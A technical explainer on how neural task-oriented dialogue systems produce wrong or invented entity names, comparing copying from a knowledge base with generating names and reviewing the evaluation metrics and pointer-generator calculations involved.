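# Copying database names instead of generating them in task-oriented dialogue: effects on wrong and invented entities

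## Background: how a dialogue system comes to state a name

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a particular task, such as booking a table, finding a petrol station or checking a calendar. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with an open-domain system, which chats without a set task. A task-oriented system usually takes its facts from a knowledge base (KB), a table of records such as restaurants with their addresses and phone numbers. An entity is a name or value in one of those records.

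A neural dialogue system can copy an entity into its reply from the knowledge base (KB) or the conversation so far, or it can generate the entity like any other word, from patterns it learned in training. Generating works as long as the KB stays the same, but once the KB changes, the system may recommend a restaurant that closed last month.

Consider a KB with three fictional restaurants:

| Name | Area | Food | Address |
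|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | north | Thai | 12 Mill Road |
| Casa Verde | north | Italian | 40 Station Street |
| Copper Pot | south | Thai | 7 Bridge Lane |

A user asks, "Is there a Thai restaurant in the north, and what is its address?" The right reply is "Blue Lantern is at 12 Mill Road", which takes two entities from one record. The other restaurants each meet only half of the request, since Casa Verde is in the north and Copper Pot serves Thai food. Suppose the system was trained on conversations about an older version of this table, in which the Thai restaurant in the north was Siam Garden, at 3 Park Row. Siam Garden has since closed and Blue Lantern has opened.

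### From separate modules to a single network

Ni and colleagues describe the traditional design as a pipeline of four modules. Natural language understanding turns the user's message into labelled values, here food = Thai and area = north. Dialogue state tracking keeps these labels, called "slots", and their values for the whole conversation, so that "north" still holds if the user adds a price limit two turns later. The system searches the KB with the stored values and gets back the Blue Lantern record. Policy learning then chooses the next action, here giving the name and address, and natural language generation turns that action into a sentence.

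The module that writes the sentence does not need information about specific restaurants. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that writes a sentence with placeholders, similar to "[restaurant_name] is at [restaurant_address]". The program keeps a pointer to one matching record and fills the placeholders from it. Replacing entities with placeholders is called delexicalisation. Because the name and address come from the same record, they always match. If the state tracker mistakenly writes area = south, the system will give the user the wrong restaurant, Copper Pot, but with its correct address.

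Pipelines have costs, however. Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*, point out that modules with separate training cannot share what they learn, and that a mistake in an early module passes to the later ones. Their survey divides the alternatives into two groups. Modular end-to-end systems, among which they count the network of Wen and colleagues, optimise the modules together but still send an explicit query to the KB. A fully end-to-end system has no explicit query and needs no labels for intermediate steps. A single network takes the dialogue history H and the whole KB and produces the reply S:

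S = F(H, KB)

Such a network can learn from plain conversations and their KBs with much less human annotation, but it no longer guarantees that the entities in a reply belong together. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*, illustrate the problem with an in-car assistant. Its KB lists the petrol station Valero at 200 Alester Ave and a hospital at 899 Ames Ct, and a network that spreads its attention over all the entries may answer "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct". They found that a single KB row could support more than 80% of the replies in their data, so most replies don't require a system to combine rows.

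Systems that use large language models borrow from both designs. A prompt in *SpokenWOZ* (2023) contains a restaurant record as structured text and an instruction to answer from that record. The restaurant agent in *DARD* (2024) receives the conversation, the number of matching restaurants and the details of one match. It must return a reply with placeholders and, separately, the value for each placeholder. The search is over before the model starts to write, as in a pipeline, but the model still produces the values.

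### Writing a reply one token at a time

A neural network reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or, in many of the older datasets, a complete name. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the network can generate. This list can be short for a restaurant task. Eric and Manning (2017) used 1,229 tokens in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*.

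Their basic model has two parts, and most of the later models keep this division. The encoder reads the tokens of the dialogue history, x_1 to x_m, and turns each one into a vector h_i, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its surroundings. The decoder then writes the reply, y_1 to y_n, from left to right. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

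p(y | x, KB) = p(y_1 | x, KB) × p(y_2 | y_1, x, KB) × … × p(y_n | y_1, …, y_(n−1), x, KB)

One early mistake can therefore lead to another. If the decoder has mistakenly written "Siam Garden is at", "3 Park Row" becomes a likely continuation because that name and address occurred together in training.

At step t the decoder has a vector of its own, s_t, which summarises what it has written so far. It compares s_t with every h_i and gives each position in the history a score u_i. It turns those scores into weights a_i that add up to 1, and uses the weights to form an average c_t of the encoder's vectors. This procedure is attention, and its effect is that positions with high scores contribute most to the next token. Finally the decoder computes a score o_w for every token w in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. In symbols:

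u_i = v · tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 s_t)

a_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

c_t = Σ_i a_i h_i

o = U[s_t, c_t]

P_g(w) = exp(o_w) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

Training adjusts the numbers in v, W_1, W_2 and U so that the correct next token becomes more probable. The second and last lines both apply the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 2 for Siam_Garden, 1 for Casa_Verde and 0 for "sorry". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

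The decoder generates tokens from the distribution P_g, which gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary, including the name of a restaurant that has closed, and none to tokens outside the vocabulary. If the vocabulary stores each name as one token and was built before Blue Lantern opened, the decoder cannot generate "Blue_Lantern", even if the KB contains it. A copy mechanism avoids this problem by letting the decoder also choose tokens from its input.

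### Kinds of entity error

A reply to the request for a Thai restaurant in the north can go wrong in at least five ways:

| Error | Example reply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Copper Pot is at 7 Bridge Lane. | The statement is true, but the restaurant is in the south. |
| Mixed records | Blue Lantern is at 7 Bridge Lane. | The name is right and the address is Copper Pot's. |
| Remembered name | Siam Garden is at 3 Park Row. | Both values come from training and neither is in the current KB. |
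| Nonexistent name | Blue Garden is at 12 Mill Road. | No restaurant of this name exists in any KB or in the world. |
| Omission | Blue Lantern serves Thai food in the north. | The user asked for an address and did not get one. |

With a wrong record or mixed records, the reply contains a wrong entity, which is in the current KB but is not the right one for this reply. Remembered and nonexistent names are both invented entities, which occur nowhere in the current KB or the dialogue. If the user asks whether Siam Garden is still open, a system that repeats the name has not invented it, even if it is not in the KB. An omission involves neither a wrong nor an invented entity.

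Most of these errors appear in the sample outputs that *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Raghu, Gupta and Mausam, 2018) prints for its own model, BoSsNet, and three others. In one dialogue the user wants the address of a particular Thai restaurant in Bangkok, and three of the four models, including BoSsNet, give the address of another Thai restaurant there. In a second, none of the restaurants in the KB appeared in the training data. The one model that cannot copy offers a London restaurant from its training data to a user who wants to eat in Tokyo. A third dialogue concerns a Pizza Hut in a retail park. One model gives its address as 7 Barnwell Road, which is not in the record, and another stops after "their address is at". Raghu and colleagues chose these dialogues as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the errors occur.

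A remembered name such as Siam Garden counts as invented, even though the restaurant once existed, because the user cannot book a table there and nothing in the KB supports the recommendation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) take a similar view in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They use the term extrinsic hallucination for output that the source material neither supports nor contradicts, and they count memorised training text as hallucination when it is absent from the input. One of their examples is a system for Hong Kong hotels that recommends the Raffles Hotel, a real hotel in Singapore. They also note that extrinsic hallucinations can be correct and even helpful in some tasks, such as summarisation, but that defence seems weak for a booking system, which can only act on the records it has.

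Their other category, intrinsic hallucination, is output that contradicts the source. Mixed records fit this category well, but a wrong record fits less well, because "Copper Pot is at 7 Bridge Lane" agrees with the KB and is wrong only as an answer to this user.

Distinguishing remembered names from nonexistent ones still helps find the cause of an error, and errors of the remembered kind depend heavily on how often the KB changes. Raghu and colleagues give the realistic examples of a cinema whose KB changes every week as new films come out, and a restaurant assistant trained on one city's restaurants and then used in another city. Each change removes names that the network can still generate and adds names that it has never seen. During training, "Siam Garden" was often the correct continuation when a user had asked for Thai food in the north, so training raised its score in that context.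 Editing the KB does not lower that score. Frequent retraining would help, but the operator would need suitable new conversations every week.

### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the experiments on this problem.

*The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) introduced DSTC2 as a test of state tracking. It consists of conversations between people and an automated restaurant-search system for the Cambridge area in England. The version Eric and Manning used has 3,235 dialogues and 452 distinct entities, with fake addresses and phone numbers.

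bAbI Dialog is synthetic. Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, generated restaurant bookings from 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the system, and arranged them in five tasks, the last of which is a complete booking. They also built two KBs of 600 restaurants each, with no restaurant, cuisine, location, address or phone number in common. One KB supplies the training dialogues and the ordinary test set, and the other supplies an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) test set, in which the restaurants are unseen entities. Comparing the two scores should therefore show how much a model depends on familiar names. Raghu and colleagues found a fault here, though: in tasks 3 and 4 the entities of the ordinary test set are missing from the training data too, so for those tasks the two tests are effectively the same.

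Wen and colleagues collected CamRest, a set of roughly 680 typed dialogues about 99 Cambridge restaurants, using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the system. In *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) used the same method to collect the Stanford Multi-Domain dataset (SMD), also known as KVRET or In-Car Assistant. It contains 3,031 dialogues between a driver and a car assistant about calendars, weather and navigation, and its KBs have only six or seven rows each. MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the four non-synthetic datasets, with 10,438 conversations between people playing a tourist and a clerk. The conversations cover seven domains, including hotels, trains and restaurants, and about two thirds involve more than one domain.

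In several of these datasets, at least as researchers have prepared them, a name of several words is a single token. A DSTC2 reply may recommend the_missing_sock and give its address as the_missing_sock_address. In the CamRest examples of Raghu and colleagues, pizza_hut_fen_ditton and its full street address are each one token. For their own model on SMD, Eric and colleagues went further and replaced values with standard labels, so that "20 Main Street" became "Pizza My Heart address". A program later restored the wording. Raghu and colleagues left that model out of their comparison because, they said, this step makes the dataset simpler.

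Tokenization affects which errors an experiment can detect. A decoder that writes a complete name as one token can choose a wrong or outdated name, but it cannot assemble "Blue Garden" from parts of two others, so any name it invents must be one it learned in training. The prompt in *SpokenWOZ* writes the same Pizza Hut branch in ordinary words, and a language model with a vocabulary of word pieces can spell that name, a closed restaurant's name or one that never existed. The older results on one-token names contain no nonexistent names, but this is not evidence about how often a language model would produce them.

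## How entity errors are measured

Most experiments on copying compare the system's reply with the reference reply, which is the reply at the same point in the recorded conversation. The scores compare different parts of the reply, so different entity errors affect them.

### Exact match

Per-response accuracy is the share of replies that match the reference token for token, and per-dialogue accuracy is the share of dialogues in which every reply matches. Bordes and colleagues reported both for a model that picks its reply from a fixed list of candidates. Eric and Manning applied them to a model that writes its own replies, which is a harder test because a reply with a single different word counts as wrong.

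These scores need only the reference replies, but they penalize every departure from the reference equally. In one example from Eric and Manning, a user wants an Australian restaurant and the reference reply asks the user to confirm the cuisine. Their model instead asks which part of town the user wants, a sensible question that is penalized as much as an invented restaurant would be. Their best model matched 48.0% of the DSTC2 replies and matched every reply in 1.5% of the dialogues.

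Exact match suits synthetic data better, because a program wrote the references from fixed patterns, so each situation has one expected wording. *DKAF* (2023), which addresses conflicts between training dialogues and their KB, uses exact match for a synthetic dataset and other scores for one that people wrote. Even on synthetic data, a model can score high and still get many names wrong. Madotto, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the bAbI bookings without showing it the KB. It matched 90.74% of the replies but completed only 31.00% of the dialogues without a mistake. Many of the replies, such as a question about the type of cuisine, contain no restaurant name, so a model can match them without the KB.

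Papers often also report BLEU, a score developed for machine translation that measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the reference. One wrong name in a long sentence lowers BLEU only slightly.

### Entity F1

Entity F1 ignores the wording and compares only the entities. For each reply, the scorer counts the entities that occur in both the reply and the reference (true positives, TP), those that occur only in the reply (false positives, FP) and those that occur only in the reference (false negatives, FN). Then:

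precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

entity F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eric and Manning micro-average the score, which means they pool the counts from all replies before calculating it, so replies with many entities influence it more than replies with few.

The calculation also requires a way to find the entities in a reply, but the usual definition does not specify one. A simple way is to match the reply against a list of known entities. Suppose the reference is "Blue Lantern is at 12 Mill Road", from the KB of three fictional restaurants. The table gives the F1 of four replies under three ways of finding entities: a list of the entities in the current KB, a list of all entities in the dataset (including Siam Garden, from the training conversations), and a reader who recognises every name.

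| Reply | Current KB list | Whole dataset list | Every name found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casa Verde is at 12 Mill Road. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Siam Garden is at 12 Mill Road. | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue Garden is at 12 Mill Road. | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| It is at 12 Mill Road. | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

One reply names Casa Verde, a real restaurant, but gives it the wrong address. It has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Another reply gives a correct address but names Blue Garden, which does not exist. A scorer that only recognizes entities on a list finds the address and misses the name, so precision is 1, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. The scorer treats the invented name as an omission and therefore scores this reply higher than the one that names a real restaurant.

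This fault affects scorers that match against a list, so it may not affect every published F1 score. Its size depends on the list and on the tokens. A list that covers the whole dataset should include every name that a model with one-token names can invent, but it cannot include every name that a language model might spell from word pieces. The definitions in the papers do not make clear which case applies, so readers have to check the scoring code before drawing conclusions about invented names from an F1 score.

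Better detection would solve only part of the problem. In the last column, Casa Verde and Blue Garden both score 0.50, because any entity absent from the reference counts as a false positive, whether or not it exists. Also, if two restaurants suit the user and the reference names only one, a reply that offers the other gets no credit for the name.

Entities that the user has already mentioned can also inflate the score. Suppose the user asks for Thai food in the north and the reference is "Blue Lantern serves Thai food in the north". If the system offers Copper Pot with the same description, "Thai" and "north" both count as correct and F1 is 0.67, although the restaurant is wrong. *DKAF* therefore also reports KB entity F1, which counts just the entities that the system could have learned only from the KB. The Copper Pot reply gets 0 on this score.

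In *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs*, Raghu, Jain and colleagues (2021) propose multiset entity F1 to correct a fault in the usual entity F1, which treats the entities in each reply as a set and so counts a repeated value only once. In their example, the reference reply offers two appointments, one on the 8th at 11am and one on Wednesday at 11am. The usual metric counts three entities because it counts 11am only once, while multiset entity F1 counts four.

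Whether entities are counted as a set or a multiset affects the scores of both incomplete and repetitive replies. "Your appointment is on 8th at 11am" contains two of the three entities in the reference set, for an F1 of 0.80, but two of the four in the reference multiset, for an F1 of 0.67. Another reply repeats "on 8th" four times. Counted as a set, it contains one entity, which is correct, so precision is perfect and F1 is 0.50. Counted as a multiset, it contains one correct entity and three surplus ones, so F1 falls to 0.25.

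The correction changed some published comparisons. On the in-car dataset SMD, the earlier model DF-Net dropped from 62.7 to 56.7, moving from second to fourth among the five models with both scores. CDNet, Raghu and colleagues' model, stayed at 62.9. On CamRest, no model lost more than 1.4 points. Multiset entity F1 detects repetition, but it still depends on how the scorer finds entities, and it does not separate wrong entities from invented ones either.

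Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because scoring scripts differ in what they count as an entity. Madotto and colleagues re-scored the KB retriever of Qin and colleagues on CamRest with a script that counts postcodes and leaves out database calls. They obtained 55.76, while Raghu and colleagues list 58.6 for the same model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses the name "Entity F1" for a different measure, which compares the records an agent created, updated or deleted with the changes it should have made. The text of the agent's replies does not affect this score.

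### Slot error rate

Slot error rate applies to pipelines. It compares the sentence with the system's decision about what to say, without any reference reply. Ji and colleagues give the formula:

slot error rate = (p + q) / N

The slot error rate is (p + q)/N, where N is the number of slots the sentence should express, p is the number it leaves out and q is the number it adds. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the system should say that the Pickwick Hotel is in the moderate price range, but its output adds that the hotel is in San Diego, which nothing in the input supports. With two slots to express, none missing and one added, the slot error rate is 0.5.

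The slot error rate counts invented values if the scorer recognises them as values, but it does not count a wrong choice of record. If the system wrongly chooses Copper Pot for a user who wants to eat in the north, and the sentence gives the restaurant's name and address correctly, the slot error rate is 0. The score also does not suit a fully end-to-end network, which produces no separate decision to compare the sentence with.

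*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a similar measure, concept error rate, and reports it separately from task success because a system can complete the task and still omit or hallucinate something.

### Inform, Success and checks on the completed task

Inform and Success are scores for a whole conversation. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) calls them the most common measures in earlier work on task-oriented dialogue. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the entities the system offers are compatible with the user's goals. Success also requires the system to supply the information the user asked for, such as the address.

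Both scores require a record of each user's goal. Madotto and colleagues note that the standard MultiWOZ scorer also requires replies with placeholders and the system's own prediction of the dialogue state. The scorer can use the predicted state to work out which records a placeholder such as "[restaurant_name]" could refer to. The score does not depend on the name that a user would eventually read, so an invented name cannot lower it.

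Madotto and colleagues wrote a scorer for plain text and tried it on DAMD, a pipeline system that writes replies with placeholders. On single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues, DAMD had scored 85.40 for Inform and 70.40 for Success under the standard scorer. When they filled in the placeholders and used their own scorer, the figures fell to 72.12 and 61.06. They conclude that filling placeholders is not a trivial step. Because both the text and the scorer changed, we cannot tell from the drop how many of the filled-in values were wrong.

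Benchmarks for language models that call tools still emphasize task completion. *τ²-Bench* (2025) can check the final database state, the agent's actions and whether the agent communicated particular information, but each task uses only some of these checks. *ToolTurns* (2026) divides a dialogue into an opening request and two follow-ups. Each part must pass a fixed set of rules before a language model judges whether the agent completed it. An agent that completes two of the three parts scores 2/3.

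Task success scores measure whether the user got what they came for. They are less informative about names, since a task can fail because of an invented restaurant, a wrong date or a missing tool call. A task can also succeed despite an invented name, for example if the agent mentions a false address but books the right table.

### Human ratings

People can judge whether an entity suits the conversation even when it differs from the reference. In the evaluation by Madotto and colleagues, the rater read the KB, the dialogue so far and the reply, then counted the entities in the reply and how many of them were correct, taking into account whether the name and its attributes belonged together. Their correctness score is the ratio of the two counts.

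On SMD this score and entity F1 rank the systems quite differently:

| Source of the replies | Entity F1 | Correct entities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DF-Net | 62.70 | 68.90 |
| GPT-2 with the KB in its input | 58.60 | 81.03 |
| GPT-2 trained on dialogues made from the KB | 59.78 | 85.56 |
| People | 60.70 | 97.92 |

DF-Net has a higher F1 than the people who wrote the original replies, although the rater found nearly a third of its entities incorrect. The human F1 of 60.70, which Madotto and colleagues took from Eric and colleagues, seems to be low mainly because two sensible replies to the same message often mention different things. The ratings come from one expert judgement for each of 255 replies, so small differences between systems are unreliable, but the gap between DF-Net and the human replies is large.

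Under the instructions, however, the rater counts only the entities in the reply that appear in the KB. In "Blue Garden is at 12 Mill Road", the rater will not count "Blue Garden", so the reply scores 100% unless the rater rejects the address for being attached to the wrong name. "Casa Verde is at 12 Mill Road" scores at most 50%, because "Casa Verde" is in the KB and is counted. The same problem arises when a program matches names against a list, but here the published instructions document it.

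In *Neural Path Hunter* (2021), which concerns open-domain dialogue based on a graph of facts, three trained workers judged whether each reply was hallucinated and, if so, whether the hallucination was extrinsic, intrinsic or both. These categories come close to the distinction between invented and wrong entities, which entity F1 does not capture. However, the method classifies whole replies, so a reply with one unsupported name counts the same as a reply with five.

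### A direct rate of invention

None of these scores gives the quantity that matters most for invented names, which is simple to define:

invention rate = stated entities that are in neither the KB nor the dialogue / all stated entities

The rate of invented entities is 0 out of 2 for "Casa Verde is at 12 Mill Road", 1 out of 2 for "Blue Garden is at 12 Mill Road", and 2 out of 2 for "Siam Garden is at 3 Park Row". Calculating it doesn't require a reference reply. A second rate, for entities that are in the KB or the dialogue but wrong for this reply, would count Casa Verde as an error, but it requires a judgement about what the user wanted.

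The difficulty is finding the stated entities without relying on the KB, since a search for KB names cannot find invented ones. The scorer also has to compare complete names, so that it does not accept an invented name made from parts of two real ones. It has to allow harmless variants such as "12 Mill Rd", or it will count them as inventions. If the system invents Siam Garden in one reply and repeats it in the next, the scorer will miss the repetition because the name is already in the dialogue, unless it disregards the system's own unsupported statements. A system that never names a restaurant gives the scorer nothing to count, so the error rate is useful only alongside a measure of omissions.

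The closest automatic measure comes from open-domain dialogue. *RHO (ρ)* (2022) uses a named entity recogniser, a program that identifies names from their form and context, to extract the entities from each generated reply. It then compares them with the entities in the dialogue history and in the facts supplied to the model. Precision is the share of generated entities supported by either source, so 1 minus precision is essentially the invention rate. The result depends on the recogniser, which might miss an unusual restaurant name.

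*Know Thy Strengths* (2021) applies the same idea to state tracking, where the predicted values do not need to be extracted from a sentence. Its Factuality score is 1 if a predicted named entity occurs in the dialogue history and 0 if it does not. The score is meant to catch entities that a model memorised in training, and the test includes a version of the data with different names. Because it scores the predicted state, it does not cover names that a system introduces later when writing the reply.

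*TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support dialogue with tools that include maps, weather and news, labels whether each reply contains factual content and whether that content is hallucinated. It calculates rates per dialogue and weights every dialogue equally, so a long conversation full of place names does not dominate the result. The labels again apply to whole replies. Some work on tool-based replies now labels the exact words that lack support, which is better suited to counting entities.

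### Checking a whole dialogue against the KB

Some errors are visible only across several turns. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) gives an example with a knowledge base of three restaurants, two Spanish and one Lebanese. The system says there are three Spanish restaurants and later offers Beirut, the Lebanese one, to a user who has asked for Spanish food throughout. Every name in this dialogue exists, and the sentence about Beirut is true by itself.

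They treat the dialogue as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, each with a limited choice of values, and rules about which combinations are allowed. The variables are the places in the dialogue that mention a KB value or a count of records, and six kinds of constraint apply to them. The examples below use the KB with Blue Lantern, Casa Verde and Copper Pot. The last column gives the share of variables that each constraint affected in the main experiment.

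| Constraint | Requirement | Example | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value has the right type. | "In the Thai" is not an area. | 100% |
| C2 | Mentions of the same value agree across the dialogue. | A request for Thai food stays a request for Thai food. | 66% |
| C3 | Values of one type within an utterance differ. | "Thai or Thai" is not a choice. | 12% |
| C4 | If the system reports no match, the KB has none. | "There are no French restaurants." | 3% |
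| C5 | If the system reports a match, the KB has at least one. | "We have Thai food in the north." | 26% |
| C6 | If the system states a number, it is exact. | "There are two Thai restaurants." | 46% |

A solver program computes every assignment of values that satisfies the constraints. If the dialogue matches one of these solutions, it is consistent. Otherwise the solver finds the most similar solution, and the differences show what to correct. In the example, changing "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna" would make the dialogue consistent.

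To test detection, Labruna and colleagues paired MultiWOZ dialogues with KBs to make 108 test cases. Half were consistent, and in the other half they had changed values at random. Using MultiWOZ's human annotations as variables, the method classified 91.6% of the cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the solver examined each turn separately, which supports considering the whole dialogue. When the language model GPT-4o extracted the variables instead, accuracy was 75.9%. New conversations have no human annotations, so this last figure is the relevant one for them.

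These numbers may still be somewhat favourable. Labruna and colleagues used the solver itself, along with manual inspection, to find and remove the roughly 10% of original dialogues that were inconsistent because of annotation errors. Random changes may also be easier to detect than a language model's mistakes. More importantly for invented names, the prompts for automatic extraction keep only area, food and price, so a nonexistent restaurant with a plausible area and cuisine would presumably go undetected.

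In a second experiment, Labruna and colleagues tested language models instead of the detector. They replaced the values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues with placeholders, in both user and system turns, and asked four models to fill them in from the KB. The best two, GPT-4o and o1, produced fully consistent dialogues in only 14% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 11% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 3%, which is below the 6% of a baseline that always inserts the most frequent value of the right type. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

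The score counts a dialogue as correct only if every variable in it is right, and some dialogues may not have been solvable. A score of 0.14 therefore does not mean that the models got names wrong in 86% of dialogues. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) reported that 56 of 131 dialogues in an earlier version of the experiment had no solution for the accompanying KB. For such dialogues, the method expects empty placeholders or values from outside the KB, but the prompt in the 2026 experiment tells the model to use only the KB. The 2026 paper groups 744 of its 950 dialogues by their number of solutions, and the remaining 206 probably have none.

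Many of the violations were wrong counts. When Labruna and colleagues dropped C6, the constraint on exact numbers, the share of consistent dialogues rose from 0.14 to 0.21, while dropping any other single constraint raised it only to 0.15. About 7% of the dialogues therefore failed on numbers alone, for example because the system announced three Spanish restaurants when the KB had two. Removing all three constraints on agreement with the KB raised the share only to 0.23, so most dialogues contained a value of the wrong type or one that clashed with another part of the conversation.

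## How a decoder copies a token instead of generating it

A decoder copies a token by using its attention weights as probabilities for the next token. The basic model uses these weights only to compute the average c_t, which helps score the words in the vocabulary. With a copy mechanism, a high weight on an input position also makes the token at that position a likely output.

### Origins of the mechanism

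Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, used attention this way for geometry problems. One task was to list the corners of the smallest polygon that encloses a set of points. Every answer is a list of input positions, so the number of possible outputs grows with the input and a fixed vocabulary doesn't work. They noticed that an ordinary model's attention already pointed at the correct corner, so they dropped the vocabulary and used the attention weights as the output distribution. On sets of 50 points, the share of exactly correct polygons rose from 38.9% with ordinary attention to 72.6%.

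A pure pointer network can output only tokens from its input, so it could answer "Blue_Lantern" but could not put the name into a sentence unless the other words were also in the input. Two 2016 papers therefore combined pointing with generating words from a vocabulary. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CopyNet, which scores vocabulary words and input positions together in one softmax. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) kept separate softmaxes for the vocabulary and the input positions, and added a small network that switches between them. In an artificial test of finding the rarest word in a sequence of seven, pointing for the 60 rarest of 600 words cut the error rate from 48.2% to 17.4%. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) used a similar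 switch to copy names from news articles when those names were rare or absent in training.

The copy mechanism in later dialogue models most resembles the pointer-generator that See, Liu and Manning (2017) introduced in *Get To The Point*. They wanted to stop a news summariser from replacing uncommon words with familiar ones. Without copying, their model wrote "destabilize" where the article had "thwart", and it named the wrong opponent in a tennis report. Gulcehre and colleagues had labelled in the training data which words to point at. The pointer-generator learns without such labels, and it adds the two distributions together instead of choosing one. Because it reuses the existing attention weights, copying adds only 1,153 trainable parameters to a network of about 21.5 million.

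### One decoding step

In this version of the earlier example, a request for a Thai restaurant in the north, the input contains both the conversation and the KB, and each name is one token. At step t, the decoder computes s_t, a_i, c_t and P_g as in the basic model. The copy mechanism adds three calculations.

It first turns the attention weights into a distribution over tokens. A token may occur at several positions, so its copy probability is the sum of the weights at all of them:

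P_c(w) = Σ a_i, over all positions i where x_i = w

It then computes the gate g, the weight given to generating. In the pointer-generator the gate depends on the average c_t, the state s_t and the vector e_(t−1) of the previous token:

g = σ(w_c · c_t + w_s · s_t + w_e · e_(t−1) + b)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets w_c, w_s, w_e and b. Finally, the gate mixes the two distributions:

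p(w) = g · P_g(w) + (1 − g) · P_c(w)

The decoder can still choose a token outside the vocabulary, for which P_g(w) = 0, because the second term can give it probability. If a token is absent from the input, P_c(w) = 0 and only the first term can contribute to its probability.

Now suppose the generator strongly favours the closed restaurant from its training conversations. It gives 0.60 to Siam_Garden and 0.05 to Blue_Lantern, which is in the vocabulary but was rare in training. The copy distribution gives 0.80 to Blue_Lantern and nothing to Siam_Garden, which is no longer in the KB and which nobody has mentioned. The outcome depends on the gate:

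| Gate g | p(Siam_Garden) | p(Blue_Lantern) | More probable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.540 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125 | Siam_Garden (invented) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300 | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.425 | Blue_Lantern (right) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.725 | Blue_Lantern (right) |

The two names are equally probable when 0.60g = 0.05g + 0.80(1 − g), which gives g ≈ 0.59. In general, let r be the generator's probability for the remembered name, q its probability for the right name, and c the copy probability of the right name. If r is greater than q, the right name beats the remembered one whenever

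g < c / (c + r − q)

If Blue_Lantern were outside the vocabulary, q would be 0 and the threshold would fall only slightly, to 0.57. The copy probability matters more. With a large KB, the attention might spread over many rows and leave only 0.15 for the right name, while the generator gives 0.95 to the memorized name, Siam_Garden. The threshold is then about 0.14, so even a gate of 0.17 would produce Siam_Garden. A system that samples its tokens instead of taking the most probable one would still write the invented name 6% of the time in the last row of the table.

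The sum in P_c can also determine which name the decoder chooses. Many dialogue models store a KB record as several short facts, each of which repeats the restaurant's name. The 0.80 for Blue_Lantern might therefore consist of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20 at three positions. At g = 0.5 the strongest single position contributes only 0.175, less than the 0.30 for Siam_Garden, so a decoder that compared positions separately would choose the invented name. Gulcehre and colleagues did take the single most probable word or position, but they always trained the model to point to the first occurrence, which may have kept the weight from spreading. See and colleagues sum the weights because they found that their model often attended to several occurrences of a word while copying it.

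### Copying without a separate gate

Eric and Manning's model, which brought copying to the DSTC2 restaurant dialogues, follows a scheme from *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) and has no explicit gate. Jia and Liang translated questions into database queries and needed to carry names such as "iowa" from the question to the query. At each step, their decoder either writes a vocabulary word or copies the token at one of the input positions. One softmax covers all of these options and uses the attention score u_i directly as the score for copying position i.

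Suppose the vocabulary scores are 2 for Siam_Garden, 1 for Casa_Verde and 0 for "sorry", and the copy scores are 3 for the position of Blue_Lantern and 1 for the position of Copper_Pot. The exponentials of these scores add up to about 11.1 for the vocabulary and 22.8 for the input, or 33.9 in total. The probability of Blue_Lantern is therefore 20.1 / 33.9 ≈ 0.59, and that of Siam_Garden is 7.4 / 33.9 ≈ 0.22.

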